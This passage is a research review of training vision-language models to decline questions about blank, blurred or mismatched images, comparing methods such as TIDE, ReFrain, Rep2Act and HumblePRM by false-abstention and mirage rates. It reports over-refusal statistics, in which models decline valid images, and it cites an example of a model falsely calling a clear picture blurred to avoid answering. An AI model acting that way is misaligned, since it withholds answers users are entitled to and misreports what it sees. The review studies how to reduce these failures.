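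Developers can adjust the balance between false abstention and mirages after training. Both of TIDE's decline messages begin with the same token, so a developer can add a constant $b$ to that token's score at the first step of the reply. A negative $b$ makes the model decline less often. In one run, $b = -1.79$ cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% and raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%. Two runs that had looked very different performed nearly alike once the researchers matched their false abstention rates, so most of the variation between runs is in how readily the model declines. Changing the training mixture has a similar effect. In a test of the second stage alone, doubling the weight of valid examples cut false abstention from 22.2% to 15.0% and raised mirages from 6.1% to 7.7%.

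Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, describes ReFrain, a method that limits how many correct answers are lost to abstention. ReFrain starts from a model already trained to answer and keeps its answers unless a linear probe on the scores for the reply's first token passes a threshold. It then substitutes the option "none of the above". Zhang sets the threshold according to the share of correct answers the developer is willing to lose. With that limit at 0.5%, ReFrain abstained correctly on 74.1% of unanswerable questions and lost 8 correct answers. A rival method that trains the model itself abstained correctly on 64.7% and lost 62, but it also corrected 41 wrong answers. Ordinary refusal training abstained more often than ReFrain and lost more correct answers. ReFrain needs a "none of the above" option, so it doesn't transfer directly to captions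 or open questions.

### Training compared with filters and prompts

Filtering out bad inputs would take less compute than retraining. Ahmed and colleagues tried eight filters and two prompts on the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the more informative results on the 500 development questions. Rejecting a valid image counts as both a false abstention and a lost answer.

| Method | Mirage rate | False abstention | Correct on valid images |
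|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| SigLIP match between picture and question | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| Disagreement among repeated answers | 27.7% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Instruction to abstain | 7.0% | 38.0% | 41.0% |
| Asking first whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% | 24.2% |
| TIDE, both stages | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
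| TIDE, second stage only | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

The best two filters matched TIDE's mirage rate but kept fewer correct answers. Ahmed and colleagues explain that a filter can only discard answers, whereas training can also change them. Some of TIDE's advantage may come from practice with this style of question. In the ablations, fine-tuning on valid images alone raised accuracy from 49.0% to 56.2%, though different graders may explain part of that gain, since the original model scores 55.2% in this comparison. It would have been fairer to apply the filters to a model that had the same practice.

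Qwen2.5-VL-7B is also a favourable case for filters, because it had the lowest mirage rate to begin with and a filter doesn't change how the model answers the bad images it lets through. On the held-out test, Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the SigLIP filter to match TIDE's false abstention rate in each of 13 configurations. TIDE had clearly fewer mirages in nine configurations, and the filter had clearly fewer in one. For InternVL3.5-8B, at 2.6% false abstention, the mirage rates were 16.5% for TIDE and 32.5% for the filter.

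Disagreement among repeated answers did poorly, as it had with Claude in Madhusudhan and colleagues' trial.

### What happens when the picture is only blurred

TIDE's training data contained no deliberately blurred pictures, but Ahmed and colleagues blurred the valid development images, or covered the middle of them, and recorded how often the model declined. This table compares the original model with the full method. An earlier section gave results for the version trained on the second stage alone.

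| Valid image | Original: declined | Original: correct | TIDE: declined | TIDE: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 9.8% | 45.4% | 29.2% | 43.8% |
| Blur of 2 pixels | 8.6% | 42.6% | 32.4% | 41.4% |
| Blur of 4 pixels | 13.0% | 36.4% | 40.8% | 33.8% |
| Blur of 8 pixels | 27.4% | 23.4% | 63.0% | 17.2% |
| Half covered | 19.0% | 30.2% | 51.4% | 25.2% |
| Three-quarters covered | 25.8% | 25.8% | 67.4% | 17.2% |

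If no reply counts as both declined and correct, the original model gave 23 correct and 49 wrong answers per hundred questions at the strongest blur, and TIDE gave 17 correct and 20 wrong. TIDE therefore gave about 6 fewer correct answers and about 29 fewer wrong ones. Under the scoring rule that Whitehead and colleagues proposed, the rise in declined questions from 29% to 63% is an improvement whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the credit for a correct one.

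TIDE also seems more likely to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. At the strongest blur, about 46% of the answers it still gave were correct, compared with 32% for the original model. Declining at random would not have raised that share.

The results still fall far short of what users need. More than half of TIDE's answers about the most blurred pictures were wrong. The 63% includes both justified and unjustified refusals, in unknown proportions, and it counts the questions that the model had already declined when the pictures were sharp.

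The wording of the refusals is also a problem. TIDE teaches a model to say either that the image is blank or that it doesn't show what the question asks about, and neither is true of a blurred photograph of the right label. A blind user who hears that the picture doesn't show the label may turn the bottle round, when holding the phone steady would have worked. The obvious next experiment is to add blurred and dark versions of each picture to the second stage, with human-written targets that describe what remains legible.

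### Training on gaps in real photographs

*From Knowing to Abstaining* uses unedited photographs instead of artificially damaged ones. Its dataset, VAD-R, has 1,852 questions, half of them unanswerable because the picture lacks the necessary evidence. Most models can recognise the unanswerable questions when the prompt asks whether a question is answerable. Eight open models identified 78.0% of them on average, and three commercial models identified 94.9%. When the prompt contained only the question, the open models declined to answer 11.4% of the unanswerable ones, and the commercial models declined 16.3%.

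The training method, Rep2Act, has the model write a marker for "answerable" or "unanswerable", then its reasoning, then the reply. One part of the loss pushes the scores of the two markers apart. Another makes the rest of the output more probable after the right marker than after the wrong one. Adding this second part reduced the share of replies that contradicted their own marker from 11% to less than 1%. These contradictory replies resembled the mixed replies from Suresh and colleagues' trained models.

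Training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's share of correct decisions to answer or decline from 56.7% to 86.3% on VAD-R's 300 test questions. Accuracy on ordinary tests such as POPE hardly changed. On two outside collections of unanswerable questions, the trained model's replies reflected the right decision only 56.8% and 55.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% and 50.6% without training. The model had learned to recognize VAD-R's kind of missing evidence much better than missing evidence in general. TIDE's good results on MMStar are consistent with this, because the kind of defect was the same in training and testing.

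### Rewards for declining with good reason

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own replies, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Choosing what to score is difficult because a reward based only on the final answer can't distinguish a model that misread the picture from one that read it correctly but drew an unjustified conclusion.

In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) score three steps separately: describing the picture, judging whether the description supports a conclusion, and replying. A small reward model marks each step right or wrong. In one of their examples, a model correctly notes that some capsules have no label but then treats them as vitamins, so the first step passes and the second fails. In another, a model describes baseball uniforms in a clear picture as too blurred to identify the team. The description step fails, so the model can't earn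 full marks by falsely reporting blur to avoid answering.

Reddy and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B with step rewards and compared it with a version rewarded only for the outcome. On 931 ambiguous images, the model declined because of the ambiguity in 48.7% of replies before training, 48.3% with the outcome reward and 61.6% with step rewards. Both rewards raised accuracy on clear images from about 47% to 54–55%. For Gemma 4 E4B, the gain on ambiguous images was smaller, from 59.0% to 63.6%.

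The size of the gain depends heavily on the grading rubric. Under a second rubric, the Qwen model's abstention rate on ambiguous images rose from 21.8% to 91.1%, a gain of 69 points, compared with 13 under the first. This difference leaves the true gain very uncertain, particularly because GPT-5.4 did the grading and had also helped select the ambiguous images, and no people checked its verdicts. False abstention on clear, safe images was 4.8% under the second rubric (11.7% with the outcome reward). Each result comes from a single training run.

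Low-quality capture is also only one of the ten categories of ambiguous training pictures, and the central question is whether a scene is safe or dangerous. A model could learn to be careful about unlabelled capsules and still invent the expiry date on a blurred milk carton.

### Partial answers in place of refusal

When a label is only partly legible, the best reply gives the part that can be read. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this for text in damaged identity cards, receipts and prescriptions. They designed the reward around three groups of characters. The model should copy clear ones, include damaged ones that a person could still recognise, and leave a space for any that nobody could read.

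The reward compares the model's text with the target by

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}},$$

where the edit distance is the number of characters one would have to change, add or delete. Suppose a label says "200 mg" but the first digit is illegible. The target is a space followed by "00 mg". A model that leaves the space scores 1, and a model that writes any digit there scores 0.83, even if it happens to guess the 2. Lucky guesses earn nothing extra, which removes the incentive that Kalai and colleagues found in ordinary tests. But an invented digit costs only 0.17 in this part of the reward, the same as a misread letter in a street name, although the wrong dose could do far more harm. A developer could give digits more weight.

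On 400 test documents, the trained model averaged 58.1 out of 100 across clear characters, damaged characters and the final answer, compared with 30.2 for GPT-4o. Most of the improvement came from supervised training on worked examples, which raised the average to 52.2 before reinforcement learning began. When the reward covered only clear characters, the model scored 44.2 on damaged ones, compared with 61.3 under the full reward. Training hardly changed how well the model read ordinary text.

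The comparison with other models probably exaggerates the gain, because those models had no practice with the required format. Some of their scores are so low (7.0 for the largest InternVL3 model) that format errors seem a likely cause. The results table also gives identical figures for the smallest and largest Qwen models in every column, presumably a copying error, so the trained model's starting score is uncertain. The scores don't separate invented characters from omitted ones. Still, of these methods, this one comes closest to giving the reply a blind user needs when a label is smudged.

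#### Stated confidence

Another kind of graded answer attaches a confidence level. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, added noise to the object that a question was about and left the rest of the picture clear. They chose a confidence level $c$ between 0% and 100% and set the number of noise steps to

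$$T_c = T_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{c}{100}\right),$$

rounded to a whole number. The model then learned to state $c$ when it saw that picture. Preference training followed, with $c$ as the better reply and $100 - c$ as the worse one. (At 50% the two are the same, so those examples teach nothing.) Noise over the whole picture did not improve calibration, which fits the finding by Vankadaru and DuTell that damage matters most when it hits the object in question.

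However, the labels measure noise, and half the maximum noise doesn't necessarily give the model a 50% chance of being right. A large bus may still be recognizable at that level when a fork isn't. Training improved the models' calibration, but it often remained poor. On one version of POPE, the average gap between Qwen2-VL's stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 48 to 42 percentage points. POPE's pictures are clear, so this test doesn't show whether the model's confidence would drop appropriately for a dark or blurred picture.

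Even without such training, models sometimes give less specific answers as an image gets blurrier. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) gives the example of Claude identifying a photograph of a famous bridge in Kyoto. On the clear picture, it named the bridge with 90% confidence. As the blur increased, it answered only "Kyoto, Japan", at 80% and then 75%. At the second-strongest blur it answered Lake Como in Italy, also at 75%, and at the strongest it said only "Lake", at 60%. The vaguer answers are the right response to a loss of detail, but Claude's stated confidence did not fall when it switched from Kyoto to Lake Como.

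### Training to see more in a bad picture

Several recent methods try instead to make the model answer correctly despite the damage. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies that it generates itself, and reports greater robustness on degraded images. *LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) hides an important object, restores it in steps, and trains the model to rank the resulting images by how visible the object is. This reduced hallucination on three standard benchmarks. The ranking could in principle also teach a model when an object is too faint to name, but the method's stated aim of reducing hallucination doesn't include teaching the model to decline.

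*CLEAR* (2026) trains a model that can both interpret and generate images. Before answering a question about a damaged image, the model can generate one of its own. The paper's benchmark covers 16 kinds of damage, including dirty lenses, darkness and motion blur, each at three strengths.

Such training suits the flawed product photographs in Garg and colleagues' study, where people could read labels that the models couldn't. It can't recover a digit that the camera never recorded, and in that case a model that first generates a cleaner image may insert a plausible digit and then report it with confidence. A developer who uses one of these methods would still need to train the model to decline and test it on photographs that no person can read.
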